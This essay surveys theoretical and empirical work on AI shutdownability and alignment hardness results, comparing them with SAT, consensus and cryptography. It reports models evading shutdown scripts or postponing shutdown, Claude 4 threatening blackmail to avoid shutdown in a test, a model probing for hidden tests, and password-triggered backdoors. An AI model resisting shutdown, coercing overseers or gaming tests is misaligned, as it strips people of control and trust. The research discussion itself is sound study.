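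Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, a POST agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. It therefore won't give up anything to delay a shutdown. In the coin example, it may still build the arm, because the arm improves its expected score in the long trajectories, where nobody presses the button. But it has no reason to give up anything to hide the arm, so people have a better chance of noticing the arm.

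In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents towards POST on small grids with coins to collect and a button that postpones shutdown. Their reward, DReST, is lower when an agent repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length, so an agent gets the most reward by varying the length at random and collecting as many coins as it can at each length. An agent that preferred one length would choose it consistently, so they measure neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choices, which is 1 bit for an even split between two lengths. They measure usefulness by the share of the coins available at the chosen length that the agent collects. Their agents scored close to the maximum on both measures. They also extend the method to language models.

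Thorstad argues that this design sacrifices a lot of performance. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 100, a neutral agent averages 50.5 coins, about half of what an ordinary agent collects. It still gets a perfect usefulness score because that measure compares it only with the best play in games of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this difference. In a game where the button postpones shutdown, the training is meant to make the agent give up those coins. The loss matters more when people want the agent to keep going. A delivery robot that was neutral about its battery running out wouldn't bother to recharge it.

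### Five goals in strict order

Nayebi keeps a complete ranking of outcomes and puts safety at the top. He starts with an impossibility theorem about agents that maximise a single stream of reward. In the worlds it covers, the agent can switch itself off and get nothing from then on, rewire its reward to a constant more than twice as high as anything it could earn without rewiring, or enter catastrophic states that its faulty reward scores as positive. He proves that no single reward meets all five requirements in every such world. The agent avoids switching itself off whenever carrying on is worth more than zero, and it rewires its reward whenever it can. In some of these worlds, the largest reward comes after a catastrophic state.

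This result follows mostly from its assumptions. Shutting down has a payoff of zero, as in the first row of the table above, and rewiring has a higher payoff than honest work by definition.

His answer is a set of five goals, which should also take less communication to agree on than a long list of human values.

| Priority | Goal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off |
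| 2 | Switch access | Minus any change in the predicted chance that the off switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Caution | Minus the average change in other measures, such as whether the power supply still works |
| 5 | The task | The value of the result, between −B and B |

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that a lower-priority goal can't outweigh a higher-priority one. Suppose B is 1, the smallest possible penalty for incaution is 0.5, and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. Acting without approval loses 20 points on deference. It could gain at most 12 points on truthfulness, 5 on caution and 2 on the task, a total of 19, so the agent always waits for approval.

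A weighted sum of five scores is still a single reward, but it avoids the impossibility theorem because its scores are bounded, which rules out rewiring, and because it rewards deference directly.

For one round of interaction, Nayebi also bounds the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something incautious when its goals and planning are imperfect. The bound is

C · (planning error + 4 × error in the learned score),

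where C depends on the gaps between the weights and is 3.2 in this example. If both errors are at most 0.001, the agent fails at most 1.6% of the time. The abstract describes the error as a mean squared error, but the theorem needs the learned score to be nearly right in every possible situation, which a low average error doesn't guarantee. Nayebi describes what remains as an ordinary machine-learning problem of data coverage, but that problem is a large part of what makes reward hacking hard to prevent.

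### Guarantees over many rounds

The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. The failure bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds, because an agent that discounts the future loses very little expected score by planning to misbehave late. The proof also requires the gain from behaving safely now to exceed anything the agent could gain later. According to Nayebi, suitable weights can ensure this only if the discount factor is below 1/3 at best. The actual limit is about 1/11, because the weights on the first three goals must all exceed the fourth, and raising them also raises what the agent could gain later. At 1/11, the agent values a reward two rounds ahead at less than 1% of its value now, and the bound over ten rounds is about 2.6 billion times larger than over one round.

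For agents that look further ahead, he suggests capping the reward. But a cap also shrinks the gain from behaving safely now, so the proof still fails for discount factors of 1/2 or more.

Two other parts of the theorem give very weak guarantees. Even if the agent never fails, the first guarantees only that a measure of lost human control, which runs from 0 to 1, has a less than 99.6% chance of passing 0.9 over 100 rounds. The second guarantees that people benefit overall, but only if every round of the task gives the maximum possible value and the agent makes no errors.

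In the one-round game, Nayebi shows that corrigibility and benefit are independent. If the overseer approves everything, a perfectly corrigible agent can carry out a harmful task. To guarantee that people don't lose on average, he uses a result from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023). This result requires an overseer who always stops the agent when its plan is expected to be worse than shutting down.

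The overseer also depends on what the agent chooses to tell them. Once the first four goals have their full scores, the agent picks the true message with the best expected task score, given the overseer's likely response, so it has a reason to mention the facts most likely to win approval. Soares and colleagues had already rejected penalties for deception because the agent would still look for ways to mislead people that the definition of deception doesn't cover.

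### Strict priorities under uncertainty

With strict priorities, a lower goal matters only when two options tie on every higher goal. A commenter on Nayebi's forum post objected that an agent uncertain about the world would in practice act only on its first goal, since its estimates would almost never tie. For example, if one plan left the off switch working with probability 99.9999% and another with probability 99.99991%, an agent whose first goal was a working switch would choose the second plan even if the first would cure a disease.

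Nayebi replied that the four safety goals are one-step tests. The agent gets full marks for deference just by waiting for approval, and the caution test compares the result of one step with doing nothing. Only the task requires looking far ahead. The commenter accepted that the formalism works, but thought it would be challenging to make a real AI system short-sighted about the safety goals in the right way.

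This reply also suggests a better proof for many rounds. If the agent can always get full marks on all four safety goals, misbehaving now can't improve its later safety scores, only its later task scores. Making the task's weight 100 times smaller would then be enough for a discount factor of 0.99. This removes the limit on how far ahead the agent can look, but the effect of errors still grows exponentially.

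The reply works best for deference, because an agent knows whether it is waiting. Switch access and caution depend on predictions, which can differ slightly between any two actions. In a weighted sum, tiny differences count for little, but then the agent may accept a small enough risk for a better result. Nayebi's proof avoids this by assuming a smallest possible penalty. If that penalty is one in a million, the weight on caution has to be more than two million times the weight on the task, and the commenter's objection applies again in practice.

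*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches. Non-Archimedean utilities are rankings in which no amount of a lower good makes up for losing a higher one.

Nayebi suggests how developers could measure each goal in a language model. For instance, they could measure deference by the probability of the token that ends an answer. He reports no training experiments, and nobody appears to have shown yet that a large model can learn the five goals in this order.

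### Whether current models stop when asked

The experiments on current models mostly test the first requirement, that a system stops when told to. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown and kept answering 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by also explaining how to shut down. Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from conflicting instructions,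 not from a fixed aim to keep running.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, test more realistic interruptions. They insert a request to stop into recordings of coding work and let the model check the operator's digital signature before it decides whether to comply. Across 63,000 tests, seven models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The table shows their results on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The last column comes from a separate test in which the model should keep working, because the request to stop is hidden in the data it is reading.

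| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped for a hidden request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without a signature, a model can't tell a real request from a forged one. Fable 5 ignored almost all the forged requests and many of the real ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed both. The theorems don't cover this problem because they assume the agent always knows whether somebody has pressed the button.

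Some models carried on even after they had confirmed that a request was genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 postponed a shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". An agent that values finishing more than stopping would behave this way, as in the first row of the payoff table. But models gave many other reasons, including doubts about the request, and on one set of tasks they gave no reason for about half of their refusals.

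Even Fable 5's clean record on Terminal-Bench 2 is weak evidence about rare failures, because the 3,000 requests came from only 50 tasks. The 3/n bound on its failure rate could therefore be as high as 6%.

The tests by Biyani and colleagues also leave out the second requirement. As they point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would score as fully compliant. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude 4 did have a chance to prevent its own shutdown. It read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

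## When a hardness result carries over to real systems

The shutdown theorems describe agents that maximise a score and always know whether somebody has pressed the shutdown button. Kimi K3 and Claude are not agents of that kind, so anyone who applies the theorems to them needs a reason to think the difference doesn't matter. Nayebi gives a general reason in his work on agreement, arguing that if alignment is hard even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power, perfect communication and no adversary, then practical settings "can only be harder".

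### What the argument covers

The argument is right about the agents' own abilities. An agent with unlimited computing power can do anything a limited agent can, so if two limited agents could agree after exchanging ten bits, two ideal agents could copy them and do the same. A lower bound for ideal agents therefore also holds for limited ones.

But a lower bound depends on more than the agents, because it is a bound on T, the worst-case complexity from the first section, which depends on the available methods, the possible instances and the standard of success. Removing methods never lowers T, while removing instances or loosening the standard never raises it, since a looser standard lets more methods qualify.

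Nayebi has in mind the change from ideal agents to real ones, which takes methods away. Other differences between the model and real life lower T. People never encounter most of the possible instances, they often accept a looser standard, and they may have methods that the model leaves out, such as starting from an AI system already trained on much of what people have written. The argument would be valid if every real solution also solved the ideal problem without outside help, but often real solutions don't.

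In the earlier example, a human and an AI each hold a private random number between 0 and 1, and agreeing on the average to within 0.01 takes about 13 bits. If their next action depends only on whether the average is above one half, they need four bits on average. The human can read out the binary digits of their number one at a time, and the AI can reply whether each digit matches the corresponding digit of 1 minus its own number. The first mismatch shows whether the average is above one half, and it comes at the second digit on average. Nayebi notes that agents don't always have to agree on full expectations, and that his framework also covers agreement on the best action.

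The effect of weakness also depends on who is weak. A problem can't get easier for a solver who becomes less able. But a learner who infers rewards from someone's choices learns more, as we saw, when the person choosing sometimes errs at a predictable rate. Less able opponents are also easier to defend against.

Nayebi is more cautious in his closing discussion, where he writes that dropping the ideal assumptions "can exacerbate" the difficulty, and that alignment is tractable in principle if people limit their objectives and exploit the structure of the task. Several hardness results from computer science have been tested in practice, with very different outcomes.

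### Satisfiability: hard in theory and often easy in practice

Satisfiability (SAT), the standard NP-complete problem, is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to each variable makes a logical formula true. Even modest formulas have far too many possible assignments to try one by one. Fichte's lecture slides *Modern SAT Solving* give the example of diagnosing a car fault, with 100 variables and about 10³⁰ possible assignments. A problem from deep space mission control has 10,000 variables and about 10³⁰¹⁰ assignments.

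Programs solve such problems anyway. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) describes a breakthrough around 2000 that made solvers orders of magnitude faster. According to *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017), modern solvers routinely handle formulas from real applications with millions of variables, but often fail on much smaller formulas that people have crafted to be difficult. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) mentions that engineers used SAT solvers to help check parts of Intel's Core i7 processor.

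The same survey points out that solvers need exponential time on random formulas, so by one natural measure the average formula is hard, not just the worst case. But the formulas engineers need to solve aren't random. *Scale-Free Random SAT Instances* (2017) lists several properties that distinguish industrial formulas. One is a small "backdoor", a set of variables that makes the rest of the formula easy once their values are fixed. If a formula has a million variables and a backdoor of 20, a solver given the backdoor needs to try only 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of values. But there are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose 20 variables from a million, far too many to search by brute force, so the existence of a backdoor doesn't by itself explain why solvers are fast.

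Another candidate explanation for solvers' success on industrial formulas is community structure, in which variables form groups with few links between them. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) proves that SAT is still NP-hard on formulas with good community structure. It also shows that formulas from a random model designed to imitate this feature of industrial formulas almost always need exponentially long proofs when there are relatively few communities. Solvers evidently benefit from something else as well, and without a full explanation nobody can promise that the next industrial formula will be easy.

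This is a precedent for optimism about worst-case results, but it differs from alignment in two ways. The structure in chip designs probably comes partly from engineers building chips in parts that people can understand, whereas nobody designs a language model's internals that way. Solver failures are also easy to see, because a solver that can't solve a formula runs out of time, and anyone can check a solution by substituting it into the formula.

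Failures of alignment may not show up so clearly. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, gives the example of a developer of superintelligent systems that gets capabilities and alignment each wrong one time in five. A mistake in capabilities produces a weak model, which the developer eventually notices and fixes. A mistake in alignment could produce a model that takes over, leaving the developer no chance to try again. At that rate, the chance of getting through five generations of systems without an alignment failure is about one in three.

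### Consensus: a choice of which guarantee to give up

Suppose several computers hold copies of a bank's records and have to agree on the order of transactions, even if one of them crashes. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic method can guarantee that they will eventually agree if messages may take any length of time. This holds for any number of computers, even if at most one can crash.

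The other computers cannot tell a crashed computer from a slow one. If they wait for it, they may wait forever, and if they go ahead without it, it may still act on a different decision. The proof starts from a situation in which either decision is possible and shows that somebody who controlled the delays could always deliver the messages in an order that keeps both possible, so the computers would never settle on one.

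In 1988 Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer showed that consensus is possible if messages eventually start to arrive within some time limit, even if nobody knows in advance when that will be. A system of 2f + 1 computers can then survive f crashes, so a group of five can lose two. Raft, a widely used consensus method from 2014, relies on timing in this way. Its designers suggest that each computer wait a random 150 to 300 milliseconds to hear from the current leader before calling an election.

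The 1985 theorem still applies to these systems. Engineers guaranteed that decisions never conflict but gave up the guarantee that a decision always comes, so the systems stop making decisions if delays are bad enough. An AI agent that stops and asks whenever it is unsure reflects a similar choice, because it may not finish the task but it doesn't act on a guess.

In practice the systems rarely get stuck for long, because the proof depends on delays that always fall on the wrong message. If each election independently has a one in ten chance of failing, ten in a row will fail about once in ten billion tries. An attacker who controlled the network could make elections fail much more often.

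### Cryptography: hard instances on purpose

Cryptographers need problems that are hard in practice, so they choose hard instances. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number. Finding at least one prime factor is trivial for most numbers, since about 92% of whole numbers have one below 1,000. People who make RSA keys therefore multiply two random primes of about 309 digits each to get a number the size of RSA-2048. In 2020 researchers factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number of this kind, with computing that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years.

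A worst-case theorem doesn't show that the instances met in practice are hard. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on an NP-complete problem, finding which numbers on a list add up to a given total. The lists needed a hidden structure so that the intended recipient could decode the message, and in 1982 Adi Shamir used that structure to break the basic version. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, and no one has ruled any of them out. In the one he called Heuristica, NP-complete problems have hard instances, but finding one takes about as long as solving it. Worst-case hardness would then hardly matter in practice. Ordinary cryptography would also be impossible, so cryptographers assume that we don't live in Heuristica.

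Cryptography also has a hardness result that is mostly irrelevant in practice. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that a cipher can be perfectly secret from an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power only if the key is at least as long as the message. People nevertheless protect whole films with 128-bit keys, because a billion computers each trying a billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try all 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them. Shannon's assumption of unlimited computing power makes the problem harder than it is in practice, whereas Nayebi's model makes alignment easier than it is in practice.

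People can deliberately choose hard instances, either to undermine AI safety or to support it. If someone trains a model to misbehave only after it receives a random 128-bit password, the flaw is practically impossible to find by trying inputs. Hardness supports safety in the tests by Biyani and colleagues, where signed shutdown requests are useful only because forging a signature is hard.

### Five questions

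The outcomes differed for reasons that we can check for any hardness result:

- Does the theorem concern some instances or most of them? If most, the measure matters, since random formulas are hard and industrial ones are usually easy.
- Does success have to be exact? A method that always reaches a decision is impossible in the 1985 model, but one that almost always does is good enough for a bank.
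- Who picks the instance? An engineer who wants an easy problem, an accident, an optimisation process and an opponent will pick very different ones.
- What help does the model leave out? The missing help may be a time limit on messages, a backdoor in a formula or a source of evidence that the theorem excludes.
- How large is the bound at realistic sizes? A bound that grows quickly can still be small for the problems people have, and one that grows slowly can be too large already.

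The table answers them for the main result in each of the nine groups.

| Hardness result | Some or most | Standard of success | Who picks the instance | Help left out | Size in an example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on many objectives | Some objectives and priors | Approximate | Whoever chooses the objectives | Pretraining, links between values | 2,660 bits for 100 objectives |
| Inferring values from behaviour | All behaviour | Approximate | The person observed | Assumptions that people share | No amount of behaviour is enough |
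| Optimising an imperfect reward | Nearly all proxies | Exact | Training | New feedback, limited optimisation | Can be a trillionth |
| Suppressed behaviour | All models with a persistently bad component | Approximate | The user | Training that removes the component, outside filters | About 20 sentences for a starting weight of one in a million |
| Testing for rare failures | All systems, if testers see only passes and failures | Approximate | Testers, then users | Near misses, access to the model's internals | Three million clean tests for a rate of one in a million |
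| Deciding whether a program is safe | Some programs | Exact | Whoever writes the program | Simpler programs, "don't know" as an answer | No limit in theory, manageable for the ACAS Xu networks |
| Learning with irreversible mistakes | Some mentors | Approximate | The environment | What the agent already knows | 0.001% chance of surviving a million steps with 1,000 questions |
| Debate with obfuscated arguments | Some arguments | Approximate | The dishonest debater | Arguments written out in full, stable arguments | About 3,000 debates to expose one false claim in 1,000 |
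| Shutdown | All agents that meet the conditions | Exact, if manipulating the button is free | Designers, through training | Gaps in preferences, separate safety goals | Payoff right to within 2 points in 10, if manipulation costs 1 point |

The bound on testing carries over most clearly. It allows for approximate success, it applies to every system, and the number of tests it requires is too large for many uses at ordinary sizes. It would underestimate the testing needed if users were more likely than testers to hit on the bad inputs. Testers can get valuable help that the bound leaves out, but they have to justify it separately, for instance by showing that near misses predict failures.

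The theorem about inferring values also carries over as stated, because behaviour alone can't distinguish a reward from its negative. It has few practical consequences as long as developers can supply the missing assumptions. The bound on agreement carries over only in the sense that nobody can beat it on the hard objectives, and it is small unless people require an enormous number of unrelated objectives.

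### Where the answers point in different directions

The theorem that nearly all proxy rewards are hackable counts any reversal, however small, so it proves almost nothing about the size of the loss. But training selects a policy with a high proxy reward, and this can turn a small flaw in the proxy into a large one. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving gives the example of a system that learns the board game Go by playing one opponent of fixed strength. If it trains for long enough, it learns to beat that opponent with bad moves and then loses badly to a strong player. How much optimisation enlarges a flaw depends on what is available to exploit and how long training continues. Both can be measured, as in *Countdown-Code*.

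Whether the hardness result for program safety carries over depends on who writes the program. Developers can choose programs that are easy to check, but an operator doesn't choose the code that an AI agent writes for itself. The operator can still refuse to run any code that a checker can't approve. As with consensus, this keeps the safety guarantee but gives up the guarantee that the system will produce an output. The theorem doesn't determine how much this reduces the system's usefulness, which is an engineering question.

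Obfuscated arguments are an obstacle to debate in practice as well as in theory. Irving recalls that they came to light in Barnes's experiments with human debaters before there was a theory of them, and he says that a theoretical model of the problem is easy to write down. But he also says that current models can manage only a couple of turns of debate before their accuracy decays, so experiments with them are unlikely to show the problem.

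With irreversible mistakes, the environment determines the instance, not an adversary, which would usually make a worst case unlikely. But the impossibility proof works even with random inputs, so whether it carries over depends mainly on how regular the right actions are. In the proof, coin tosses determine which actions are right. An agent that deletes files faces much more regular rules, such as "don't delete the only copy", though the exceptions to them may be hard to spot.

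The result on suppressed behaviour appears to carry over best, since users pick the text and a few dozen sentences are easy to write. But the five questions don't cover whether a real system meets a theorem's conditions, and if it doesn't, the answers in the table don't matter. Wolf and colleagues assume a component that keeps behaving badly whatever text comes before, and Llama 2 behaved as if it had one in only one of their two experiments. The shutdown theorems have the same weakness, because nobody has shown that current models have the kind of stable preferences Thornley assumes.

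### A security problem or a search

Irving describes the uncertainty about the picker using two extremes. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Edmund Lau's write-up of Irving's October 2025 talk, borrows the idea of possible worlds from Impagliazzo and calls these extremes Adversaria and Basinland. In Adversaria, alignment is a security problem. Capable systems find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so one weak link can be fatal and a partial solution may only create false confidence. In Basinland, alignment is hard but nobody is working against the developers. Training has "basins of attraction", regions of behaviour from which further training pulls a model towards a stable end state. If developers get a model close enough to a good basin, training corrects their remaining errors, and several partial solutions can add up to one that works.

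Worst-case theorems are a good guide in Adversaria, because the AI system itself looks for the worst case. In Basinland they matter less, and developers should care more about how models typically turn out. Irving doesn't claim to know which world we are in, and he thinks the answer may depend on how developers train and deploy AI. He also points out that we could be in Basinland without knowing it. Worst-case theorems are already relevant to chatbots, because human attackers search for bad prompts whatever the model itself is like. Whether models themselves behave adversarially is still an open question, and the evidence is mixed. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol probing for hidden tests, which is adversarial behaviour, but it was overt enough for people to notice.

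Irving warns against dismissing theory because real training is messy, which is the opposite of Nayebi's mistake. If theory contains a key obstacle, he says, the obstacle is "somewhere in the mess too". But an obstacle can exist without anyone running into it. Hard SAT formulas exist, for example, but chip designers seldom encounter them. Someone still has to check whether the obstacle arises in practice, as Barnes did with debate.

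He also argues that evidence of hardness is useful in itself. We lack widely accepted arguments that alignment is easy or hard, and good evidence either way could inform policy, deployment decisions and estimates of how much time people need. In the 80,000 Hours interview he adds that a model showing that alignment is hard might persuade people to pause, or to use more data and take more care with a method that might work. It could also narrow the search for a better method. As a precedent, he cites the question of whether P equals NP, where three of the most celebrated results are proofs that whole families of arguments can't settle it.

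Debate research gives some support to the last point. The obfuscated arguments problem led to the prover-estimator protocol, whose designers knew exactly what they had to get around. Irving still doesn't think anyone has a good solution. But evidence of hardness is this useful only if it is specific. A developer can't act on "some policies are unsafe to optimise", but can work on "the judge can't tell an honest long argument from a dishonest one when neither debater can find the flaw".

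### Worst cases as a research method

In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano uses worst cases to design methods rather than to prove that none exist. He wants a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends with "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He alternates between proposing a method and inventing a story about how it fails.

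In one of Christiano's stories, an AI plans by predicting what its cameras will show and choosing the futures that people rate highly. If it understands the world better than its raters, it may find a plan that takes control of the cameras and shows the raters a pleasant fiction. Christiano doesn't know whether or when this would happen, but he finds it plausible enough to reject the method and look for another.

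He thinks aiming for the worst case can make the work easier. Inventing one failure is quicker than predicting how a method will behave in practice, toy cases are enough to rule a method out, and nobody has to forecast what future AI systems will be like. A method that works in the worst case also works in typical ones, so finding one would be very valuable. We would learn less from a worst-case failure, since a method with one conceivable failure may still be the best available.

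The hard instance can be unrealistic in its details, but it has to be possible. One of Christiano's stories involved an AI that simulates the physical world atom by atom. He then noticed that the AI can't do this if its own computer is part of that world, so the story contradicted itself. A modified version, in which the AI uses an unfamiliar but less detailed model, avoids this contradiction. Many hardness results show only that the mathematics permits a bad instance, without checking whether one could exist.

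Christiano accepts that his worst case is vaguer than a theorist's, because nobody can write down a complete story about the world the way a theorist can write down the exact network on which an algorithm is slow. He notes that cryptography also began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at precise definitions. In 2021 he put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. If he failed, he hoped to combine the failure stories into an account of why alignment might be impossible, which he also considered a kind of victory.

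A discussion under the post shows how "most" can mislead. One commenter objected that optimising for almost anything produces egregious misalignment by default. Another replied that most possible bridge designs would fall down too, yet newly finished bridges usually stay up. The response was that somebody has to be able to sketch a bridge that won't fall, and nobody can yet do this for advanced AI. Both replies are right. The share of possible designs that fail would predict the outcome if people chose at random, which they don't, but the comparison with bridges only helps once engineers know how to choose.

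### When approximate success is not enough

Großmann treats the hardness results as evidence against the hope that somebody will solve alignment once and for all and that development can then safely proceed. He doesn't claim that every alignment problem is unsolvable. His position is well supported as a claim about universal guarantees, although the theorems he collects use different definitions of alignment and so don't form a single impossibility proof.

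His more interesting argument concerns approximate success, the usual reply to an exact theorem. He says a small failure rate may not be good enough because rare failures accumulate over millions of uses, one failure can spread to other systems, and competition may favour systems that drift away from what people intended.

Making failures rarer offsets accumulation, but it may not be enough if failures spread. This can happen when an agent copies its peers' misconduct, as one did in the Hugging Face attack. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. If R is 0.5, one initial failure leads to two in total, and if R is 0.9, it leads to ten. If R is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit, and making the initial failures a thousand times rarer only delays the outcome. Großmann gives no estimate of R, which surely depends on how much access agents have to each other. Operators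 can lower R by isolating agents, even if no agent becomes better aligned.

Großmann also argues that a group of individually aligned agents may not be aligned as a group. He cites experiments by Shen and colleagues (2026), in which organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. As he says, none of the studies he cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. Still, this problem could make alignment harder in practice than in the ideal models, most of which contain one AI system and one or two people.

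He recommends that developers and institutions monitor deployed systems continuously and prepare to respond to harm, instead of relying on certification before release. The testing bound is enough to justify this advice, because a developer who can't run three billion clean tests before release has to keep looking for failures afterwards. The advice doesn't depend on undecidability or on any worst case.
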